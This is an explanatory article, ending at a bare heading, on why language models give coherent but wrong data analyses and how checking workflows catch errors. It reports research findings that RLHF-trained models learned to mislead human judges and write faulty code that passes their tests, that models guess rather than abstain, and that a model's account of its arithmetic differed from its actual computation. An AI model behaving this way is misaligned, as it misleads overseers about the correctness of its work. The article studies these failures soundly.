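# Why language models give coherent but wrong data analyses, and how checking workflows try to catch the errors

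## What coherence and correctness mean in a data analysis

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, such as answers, summaries, translations and computer code. Many people now use these models to analyze data. A user supplies a table or a folder of documents and asks a question, and the model returns a number, a chart or some paragraphs of findings. The result usually reads like competent work, but it is sometimes wrong, and a reader who has not gone back to the data has little basis for telling which analyses are wrong. Researchers have responded with workflows that check an analysis before anyone relies on it.

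A *prompt* is the user's input to the model. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *scaffolding* as extra software that helps a model with certain tasks, such as access to a calculator app. In data analysis, scaffolding usually includes tools such as a file reader, the programming language Python or a database. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and can use such tools. It might write a few lines of code, read the output and use it to choose the next step. *Single-shot generation* goes from question to answer in one pass, with no separate check. An *extract-then-check workflow* first pulls the data into a structured form, such as a table, then tests that form against the source before using it.

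### From a question to a figure

*PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that divides an analysis among four agents. One clarifies what the user wants, one finds the datasets, one writes and validates the statistical code, and one writes the report. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the middle steps further. It notes that to turn a question into code, an analyst has to choose a source, a scope, a meaning for each field and a definition of the statistic. Together, the two papers give about seven steps, and a very small table of orders is enough to illustrate them.

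| Order | Quarter | Region | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Q1 | North | 100 | paid |
| A2 | Q1 | North | 60 | paid |
| A3 | Q1 | North | 40 | refunded |
| A4 | Q1 | South | 90 | paid |
| B1 | Q2 | North | 120 | paid |
| B2 | Q2 | North | 72 | paid |
| B2 | Q2 | North | 72 | paid |

The question is how much net revenue in North grew from Q1 to Q2, counting paid orders once each.

1. Reading the question. It asks for a percentage change, in net revenue, and it includes a rule about which orders count.
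2. Choosing sources. Here there is one file. A real company might have an export from the shop, a finance ledger and last year's spreadsheet, all with a column for revenue.
3. Setting the scope. North only, two quarters only, so A4 drops out.
4. Interpreting the fields. "Refunded" means that the money went back, so the 40 in A3 is not revenue. The order number identifies a sale, so the second B2 row is the same sale entered again.
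5. Transforming. The analyst removes the refund and the repeated row, then groups the remaining rows by quarter.
6. Calculating. The sums are 160 and 192, and (192 − 160) / 160 = 20%.
7. Writing up. A sentence reports the 20% and, ideally, how the analyst got there.

Slips over A3 and B2 produce three other answers.

| Counts the refund? | Counts B2 twice? | Q1 | Q2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
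| no | no | 160 | 192 | +20% |
| yes | yes | 200 | 264 | +32% |
| no | yes | 160 | 264 | +65% |
| yes | no | 200 | 192 | −4% |

The arithmetic in every row is right, and no row would cause an error message. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, `SELECT quarter, SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'North' GROUP BY quarter` is a valid query, and it returns 200 and 264. Fixing only one of the two mistakes makes the answer worse in this example, because the mistakes partly cancel. An analyst who starts from 32% and fixes only the refund gets 65%, and one who fixes only the duplicate gets a fall of 4%. Both are further from the correct 20% than 32% is. So a reader can't judge whether an analysis is sound by how reasonable its final figure looks.

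### Coherence, correctness and three tests

*Coherence* is how well the parts of an answer fit each other and the form that readers expect of an analysis, regardless of the data. *Correctness* is agreement with the data and with the user's question. An answer is *plausible* if it looks right to a reader who has not checked it. In 2025 a group of researchers accused the field of mistaking coherence for correctness, but evaluators can separate the two. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a paper on how training can make models misbehave, used a language model to grade answers from 0 to 100 for coherence alone. Under its grading instructions, a completely incorrect answer can still earn 100. "Net revenue in North grew 32%, from 200 to 264" would deserve full marks even if the data contradicted it. The scale does not separate the two perfectly, though, because the top grade also requires an answer free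 of hallucinations, which a grader who sees only the question and the answer often cannot check.

A *hallucination* here is a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model. A *silent error* is a wrong result that arrives with no error message or warning. Yan and colleagues counted 405 silent errors among 580 runs in which one data-analysis agent scored zero. The two categories overlap. The 32% is certainly a silent error, but whether it is also a hallucination depends on how broadly the word is defined, since every number behind it comes from the table.

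"Is this answer right?" tends to run together three tests, which need different amounts of information. Whether an answer is consistent with itself, a reader can settle from the answer alone. Whether it matches the source takes the data as well. Whether it answers the question takes, on top of that, some knowledge of what the person asking meant. Four possible write-ups of the orders table come apart on these tests:

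| Write-up | Consistent with itself? | Matches the source? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From 160 to 192, up 32%" | no | the amounts do, the percentage does not | no |
| "From 150 to 180, up 20%" | yes | no | only by luck |
| "From 200 to 264, up 32%" | yes | yes, as sums of all North rows | no |
| "From 160 to 192, up 20%" | yes | yes | yes |

Research on hallucination makes nearly the same division. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, distinguish outputs that contradict themselves, outputs that contradict or misread the material supplied, and outputs that fail to follow the instruction. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) had already made much the same distinction. The categories are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. Xu and colleagues trained a model to sort faulty outputs into eleven finer types. On their own test set, it correctly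 distinguished hallucinated from sound outputs 89% of the time, but it noticeably confused contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output.

*ConDABench* (2025) gives a simple example of failing the source test, in which a model reports that sales rose 15% in 2020 when the data contain no such figure or do not cover 2020 at all. A reader can't detect the error from the sentence alone and needs the figure's *provenance*, the record of which source, run or calculation it came from.

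The third test fails more quietly. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, imagine three analysts who want to know how many distinct products bought in November later came back. Two of them work by hand and find two products. The third asks an AI assistant how many "items" buyers returned, skims the explanation and the code, and accepts the answer, 5. The assistant had counted units. Its 5 is a true fact about the data and a wrong answer to what the company wanted to know, and the analyst notices only on comparing results with the others. (The paper's description of the correct route has both colleagues filter for orders marked as *delivered*, which cannot be how one finds returns. It is an easy slip to read straight past.)

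The assistant in that story arguably did nothing wrong, since "items" can mean units. This seems to be a limit in the definition of correctness, because when a question has two reasonable readings, no answer is simply correct until somebody picks one. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) make this precise for prediction tasks. The agent should go ahead if the prompt and the data together allow only one framing, and ask if they allow more. To test this, they took clear tasks and made them ambiguous. In one about bike-sharing demand, the original prompt said to predict `count`. They renamed that column `val_1`, added a decoy column `val_2` with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to "predict value". An agent that picks the decoy will still train a working model and submit a well-formed file. The five agents in the study chose the wrong target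 on 39–63% of such tasks, and none flagged the ambiguity.

The orders question mostly avoids this problem because it includes its own counting rule. If the question had used only the word "revenue", the 4% fall would be a defensible answer about gross order value. The 65% figure is not defensible unless B2 was really two sales under one number, and only someone who knows the order system could determine that.

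Sometimes the correct response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or stating that the data cannot answer the question. Without the status column, for instance, nobody could work out net revenue from the orders table. A model could still remove the duplicate, add up the rows and report a 4% fall, and the code would run. *TrustDABench* (2026) tests for this and finds that strong models can follow "executable but unsupported analysis paths". It also tests whether models still reason correctly when the same data arrive in a different but equivalent layout. Shuffling the seven rows of the orders table, for example, should not change the 20% figure.

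### When passing a check is evidence

Whatever does the checking is a *verifier*: a program, a model or a person. Two rates describe how well it works. The *catch rate* d is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the *false alarm rate* f is the share of right answers that it flags. Suppose a share e of all answers is wrong before any check. Then a share e(1 − d) is wrong and passes, while a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is right and passes, so among the answers that pass the wrong share is

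$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. One check, in which a reader judges whether the answer reads well, flags 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. A second check, which compares the answer with the data, flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. These rates are made up for illustration.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers that pass | Wrong among those |
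|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 20% |
| "It reads well" | 20 | 16 | 964 | 18.7% |
| Against the data | 140 | 40 | 820 | 7.3% |

Reading for sense barely changes the error rate. It would catch "from 160 to 192, up 32%", but no other kind of mistake in the earlier table. Passing a check is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers fail it more often than right ones, meaning d is larger than f. If d and f are equal, the formula returns e, the original error rate, however strict the check seems. If right answers fail more often, a pass is evidence that the answer is wrong. This could happen if careful analyses include more caveats and the reader prefers a clean story.

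The better check withholds 18% of all answers, including 40 that were right. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats such rejections as reducing throughput rather than accuracy, which holds for a system that can generate another answer and try again. The share of withheld answers that are right depends on the error rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would flag 35 of them along with about 48 right ones, so most of the withheld answers would be right.

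When a stronger model lowers e in the formula, d is likely to fall too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Their true negative rate is d, and their true positive rate is 1 − f. They found that errors from stronger models are harder for a verifier to detect. Suppose a better model halves the error rate to 10%, but its errors are subtler and the catch rate drops from 70% to 40%. The share of passing answers that are wrong then falls only from 7.3% to 6.6%. Zhou and colleagues did not study data analyses, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the direction seems likely to be the same.

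The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. *Odds Law* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule that passing a check multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1 − f)/(1 − d). In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. Passing the check against the data multiplies them by about 3.2, to nearly 13 to 1, while passing "it reads well" multiplies them by only 1.09. A second check with the same rates as the data check would raise the odds to about 40 to 1, or 2.4% wrong, if it catches 70% of the errors the first one missed.

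That proviso often fails. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* treats the chance that a wrong answer passes as varying from answer to answer, so some errors pass nearly every time. If the second check misses the same 60 wrong answers as the first and wrongly rejects 5% of the remaining right ones, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises slightly, to 7.7%. The orders table has an error of this sort. A verifier that re-adds all the North rows will get 200 and 264 every time and approve the 32% rise. A verifier that compares the number of rows (seven) with the number of distinct order numbers (six) will detect the duplicate. It will then approve the analysis that removes the duplicate, keeps the refund and reports a 4% fall.

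## Why training favours plausible answers

Language models go through two main stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences and scored tasks.

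The pretraining objective rewards resemblance to the training text, and a false sentence can resemble that text as closely as a true one. In a quarterly report, for example, "up 32%" is about as likely a phrase as "up 20%". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead models to produce falsehoods even if the training text were error-free. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

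### A lower bound on errors

The argument starts from a set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). The training text contains only members of V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

The central step is to turn the text generator into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. The task is to say of each item whether it is valid, and Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. If the model misclassifies a share err<sub>iiv</sub> of the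 items, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures *calibration*, or how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. Here it is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

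The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The errors share half of the test evenly, so each appears with probability 1/(2|E|), and the model generates the accepted error at least twice as often as the test shows it. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model gave that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model still puts the right total probability on the texts below the threshold, but the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must be on errors.

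For example, suppose that a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

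A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives the date, this model's calibration error, δ, is 1, and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero. Avoiding errors on such facts therefore requires poor calibration. Pretraining pushes toward good calibration, because if scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would fit the training text better, training has not finished.

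Real training text mentions some birthdays constantly and others once, perhaps in an obituary. For this case Kalai and colleagues use the *singleton rate* sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that consists of things seen once. If 20% of birthday mentions are one-offs, roughly 20% of future birthday questions will concern dates that the text never gave. With N training examples and at least |E<sub>c</sub>| wrong answers to each question, the bound, which holds with probability of at least 99%, is

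$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

People usually shorten the bound to say that a singleton rate of 20% implies a hallucination rate of at least 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula gives a minimum of about 19% with a billion examples but less than 8% with a million, so the short version is a good approximation only for very large collections. The bound cannot be much improved, since Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate.

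### Recurring patterns, one-off facts and supplied data

Pretrained models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Grammar and spelling are even easier, because their rules also apply to sentences that weren't in the training text. A model can presumably learn the style of a business report in the same way, since thousands of reports open with a headline change, give the two figures behind it and name a cause. But no training text contains the Q1 orders from North. If asked about them without the table, a pretrained model would probably produce a well-formed sentence with an invented number.

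Language models also make errors on questions that require no obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which are a poor representation for counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. Invented references may have a similar cause, because most publications appear in several places and so have a low singleton rate.

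The theorem covers only pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language.

A larger gap between the theorem and data analysis is that the model does not have to recall the amounts in the orders table, which are in the prompt or in a file. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the theory, finds no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a source document, because one can compare the output with the source and discard the mismatches. It finds none for arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules. The 32%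 rise in the orders example is therefore a different kind of error from an invented birthday.

Interpreting ambiguous data does resemble the birthday case, though. If neither the table nor the question shows whether the two B2 rows are one sale or two, the model can't derive the answer and will most likely apply the convention most common in similar tables. The same is true of undocumented status codes and columns with names like `val_1`. The theory probably applies more to interpreting fields than to adding them up.

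Access to sources also doesn't ensure that a model reports them accurately. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, starting from 950 deliberately difficult questions. For the first three subjects, an automated judge looked up each cited source and checked whether it supported the claim. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. A typical failure was citing a real source for a detail it does not contain. One answer stated that a test called SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper it cited requires answers that do not change over time. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so the 30% is approximate. The models tested are also about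 a year old.

### Scores that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability c of being right, answering scores c points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better policy however small c is.

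Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an unhelpful "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The grading method can have a large effect on rankings. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column here subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones.

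| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't seem to be due to less knowledge, since it scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2% when the prompt told both models to make their best guess.

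The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering with confidence c then earns, on average,

$$c - (1 - c)L$$

This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L/(1 + L) equal to a chosen confidence t gives the penalty L = t/(1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile only above t. Suppose a model analyzing the orders table has a 60% chance of being right that the second B2 row is a duplicate, and the rest of its analysis is correct.

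| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain or ask |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain or ask |

(The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Penalties of this kind are common in research on hallucination, but graders have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, instead of using the same level of caution everywhere, as it must when the penalty is hidden. They also call for adding such rules to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have had little influence.

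To test this, they tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With open rubrics, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, and at a penalty of 1 Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The comparison at zero penalty is harder to interpret, because there the safeguard chose the better of two answers and never abstained.

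Even when told the penalty, the models judged poorly when to answer. They abstained more as it rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than refusing every question. The evidence that leaderboards cause guessing is also indirect. It rests on the observation that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, and the paper does not test this by training the same model under both rules.

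The scheme would need some adapting for data analysis. It treats a whole response as right, wrong or an abstention, but a useful analyst might report the 20% and add that it assumes B2 is a single sale. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three-way division is simple and that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A manager who asks for net revenue growth is unlikely to mention how much harm a wrong figure would do.

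### Training on human preferences

A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. When people cannot easily check an answer, they have to rely on how good it looks, so RLHF can reward persuasive answers whether or not they are correct.

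The clearest demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had three to ten minutes per item to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced the judges more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges approved rose by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. In the previous section's formula, the catch rate fell and the error rate did not. Some of the changes were closely related to coherence. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests the judges came up with. The models were small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for an expert working with a current model.

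However, Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognize a misconception or look it up, but they can't do that with a subtly wrong argument about a long passage. This may explain much of the difference in results, though no study cited here tests it directly. Song and colleagues also found in 2025, as cited by Fan and colleagues, that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. A question about net revenue is unanswerable when the status column is missing.

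Replacing human raters with models does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics. A developer who trains a model against such a grader would be rewarding answers for looking correct.

### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual recall in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers were wrong.

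Current models differ enormously. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 50%. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. (The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the models' maximum effort setting.)

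A high rate doesn't imply a lack of knowledge, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. The firm also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none for refusals. Together, these figures are enough to estimate how three of the models would rank under different penalties for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
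|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | **65** | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 58 | **54** | **44** | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | **29** |

Each of the three models ranks first under some penalty for wrong answers. The estimates involve rounding, and the models might have answered differently if the prompt had stated a penalty, which is why open rubrics state it. Still, choosing by accuracy alone would select the model with the most wrong answers of the three. Some of the incentives may be changing. The net score counts toward Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise to fewer hallucinations.

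A year earlier, models guessed more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most accurate models at launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 39% of questions correctly and had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. These tests all measure whether a model abstains when it cannot recall a fact. None of them involves a data file, so they may or may not predict whether a model will stop when a table lacks the column it needs.

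### Whether models confuse the two

The evidence suggests that language models often contain some information about correctness that their answers do not express. A plausible but wrong answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model cannot distinguish plausible answers from correct ones.

Some of a language model's uncertainty shows in the probabilities it assigns to answers. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When it gave an option a probability of 70%, that option was right about 70% of the time. Its calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Readers of the final answer don't see these probabilities, and a sentence such as "Net revenue grew 32%" reads the same whether the model's confidence is 55% or 99%.

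Other evidence comes from *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small classifiers, or *probes*, to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. On test sets that were half true and half false, the probes were right 71–83% of the time, depending on the model. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found cases in which the activations indicated the correct answer even though the model repeatedly generated a wrong one.

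These titles claim more than the experiments establish. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use it when generating text. Orgad and colleagues also found that detectors trained on one dataset often failed on others, and Wen and colleagues found that probing did not reliably expose the misleading answers that RLHF had produced. It is also unclear what a probe would detect in the orders example. The totals 200 and 264 are correct sums of the North rows, so an internal signal of correct arithmetic could be strong even though the analysis includes a refund and a duplicate.

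*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces some of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at an answer. The model appears to decline questions about people by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names suppress this refusal. Hallucinations can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model doesn't know the relevant fact. In such cases the model fails to act on its lack of knowledge, which is different from mistaking a plausible answer for a true one.

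The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another determined that the last digit had to be 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The answer was right and the explanation was coherent, but it did not describe the model's actual computation. Models learn to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learn to do arithmetic separately, so their explanations need not match their computations.

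The tracing method has serious limits. It works on a simplified replacement for parts of the model, it captures only some of the computation, and the researchers reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two-digit sum shows that a model's explanation can differ from its computation even when the answer is correct, but one example from an older model can't show how often this happens in current ones. A model's report that it removed the refund and the duplicate before adding up the orders is weak evidence that it did so, and the code it ran is much better evidence.

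## Analyses that run without error and are still wrong

Each of the seven steps from a question to a written answer can go wrong while the code runs normally. In the table below, a model makes one mistake with the orders data and does everything else correctly. (The forecast tab and the list of instalments are additions to the example.)

| Step | Mistake | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Counts paid orders instead of adding up revenue | 0% |
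| Choosing sources | Reads a forecast tab, which has 160 and 200 | +25% |
| Setting the scope | Misses A2, which a filter hides | +92% |
| Interpreting the fields | Treats the refunded order as revenue | −4% |
| Transforming | Joins the orders to a list of instalments, which repeats B1 | +95% |
| Calculating | Divides the increase by the Q2 total | +17% |
| Writing up | Credits the growth to a marketing campaign | +20% |

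A *join* matches rows from two tables by a shared key, such as the order number. If the buyer of B1 paid in two instalments, the joined table has two B1 rows, each with the full 120. The mistake in the last row leaves the figure correct, so recalculating the figure would not reveal the mistake. A write-up can also attach a correct number to the wrong experiment, or give a rationale that the query contradicts.

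### Wrong tabs and missing rows

An analysis can go wrong in many more places in a real workbook. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about a complete workbook or CSV file. The files have 2.18 million filled cells in total, and the largest workbook has 60 sheets. Most requests don't include hints about where to look. The agents had Python, spreadsheet software and up to an hour per attempt.

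Experts supplied 791 yes-or-no criteria, about 11 per request. A judging agent that could open the file checked each attempt against them, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. The median across 20 model configurations was 19.3%.

A model could get scores like these even if most statements in its answers were true. If it met each of 11 criteria with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, it would pass 0.92<sup>11</sup>, or 40%, of its attempts. The scores also presumably understate how well models do office work in general, because the professionals started from workflows in which leading models had already failed them. The benchmark is more useful for showing what failures look like.

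One task was to make a table of tenancies with discounts about to end or "actionable breaks", meaning a usable right to end the lease early. Nine tenancies qualified. The model, Muse Spark 1.3, correctly listed the six with discounts about to end but left out three that qualified only through a break clause. Those three were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. The answer had a *precision* of 6/6 (all six listed tenancies qualified) and a *recall* of 6/9 (it included six of the nine that qualified). A reviewer who checked only the listed tenancies against the workbook would find no mistake. To find the omissions, the reviewer would have to search the workbook for every tenancy that meets either condition.

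GPT-6 Astra had the same problem with a clinical data dictionary. When asked for the codes that identify housebound patients, it gave three, each with the right value, but missed five others in the dictionary. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the wrong source when asked for the location of an electrical cabinet. It named a cabinet from a list of signals, but the right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto another sheet.

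The fourth failure that Garre and colleagues describe is the most worrying. GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. It stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, a detail that mattered. Another tab did identify this party and showed that only one of the products had clearance. To a reader, the false statement would look like a careful analyst admitting a gap in the data.

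In all four cases the agent could have found the evidence. Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook. By design, 24 of the 70 tasks require choosing among sources. In some workbooks, for example, a summary total omits a row or a tab's name gives the wrong year.

### Misread fields and rows that are not data

A model that opens the right file can still misread its layout. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman describe a task about monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Each date in the file came with a single string of company symbols separated by commas. A model that expected a more common layout kept rewriting its code and finally produced nothing. Chen and Arifuzzaman note that if the model had kept only the first symbol in each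 row, it would have produced a normal-looking table that tracked one company instead of the index. This second outcome is hypothetical, but it shows that the same misunderstanding can cause either a visible failure or an error that goes unnoticed.

The benchmark uses ten groups of tasks with known hazards, such as unconverted units, missing coverage and *survivorship bias* (for example, studying only the companies that stayed in an index). It has separate scores for whether the data are right and whether the agent mentions the hazard. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57% of the hazards when the prompt named none of them. When the prompt hinted at a hazard, the model mentioned the required one 76% of the time.

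Results varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 together missed 1 of 38 unit problems but 36 of 37 cases where the documentation did not match the file's format. The mismatches seem to come from a single dataset on river flow, so that result may not generalize. Both models are also less capable than current ones.

Cleaning data requires judgments about which rows to keep. In a case from *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to prepare health statistics according to a README file and then count the remaining countries and rows. The file explained that some countries had dropped out because their number of doctors was missing or impossible to infer. The agent deleted every row with an empty value for doctors without exploring the data enough to understand the rule. Its code ran normally, but the final count was wrong.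 The output even showed that one intermediate table was empty.

Across 57 data-analysis tasks, Xi and colleagues found that most problems arose in preparing the data, not in analyzing it. Misread instructions were the most common cause of failure, at 27%, though this figure is approximate because a language model assigned the causes. The best proprietary models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved about 39% and 40% of the tasks. Both models are now more than a year old.

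A table can also contain rows that are not data, such as subtotals. If the orders table had an extra row labeled "Q2 North total, 192", a model that added up the column would count Q2 twice. It would get 384 and report growth of 140%. *TrustDABench* tested this by adding rows labeled as summaries, samples or checks. Of the 12 changes in the test that should have been harmless, this one caused the most errors for all eight models. For seven models, the second most damaging change was reorganizing a workbook's sheets so that they had to be combined differently to get an answer. Changing the order of rows or columns did relatively little harm.

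Overall, after such changes, models got wrong between 9% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 37% (Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model) of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Some of these errors would presumably have occurred on a plain rerun, since models don't give the same answer every time. But the hardest group of changes led to errors 2.8 times as often as the simplest group, so the layout must account for a good part of them.

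### Valid arithmetic on an invalid design

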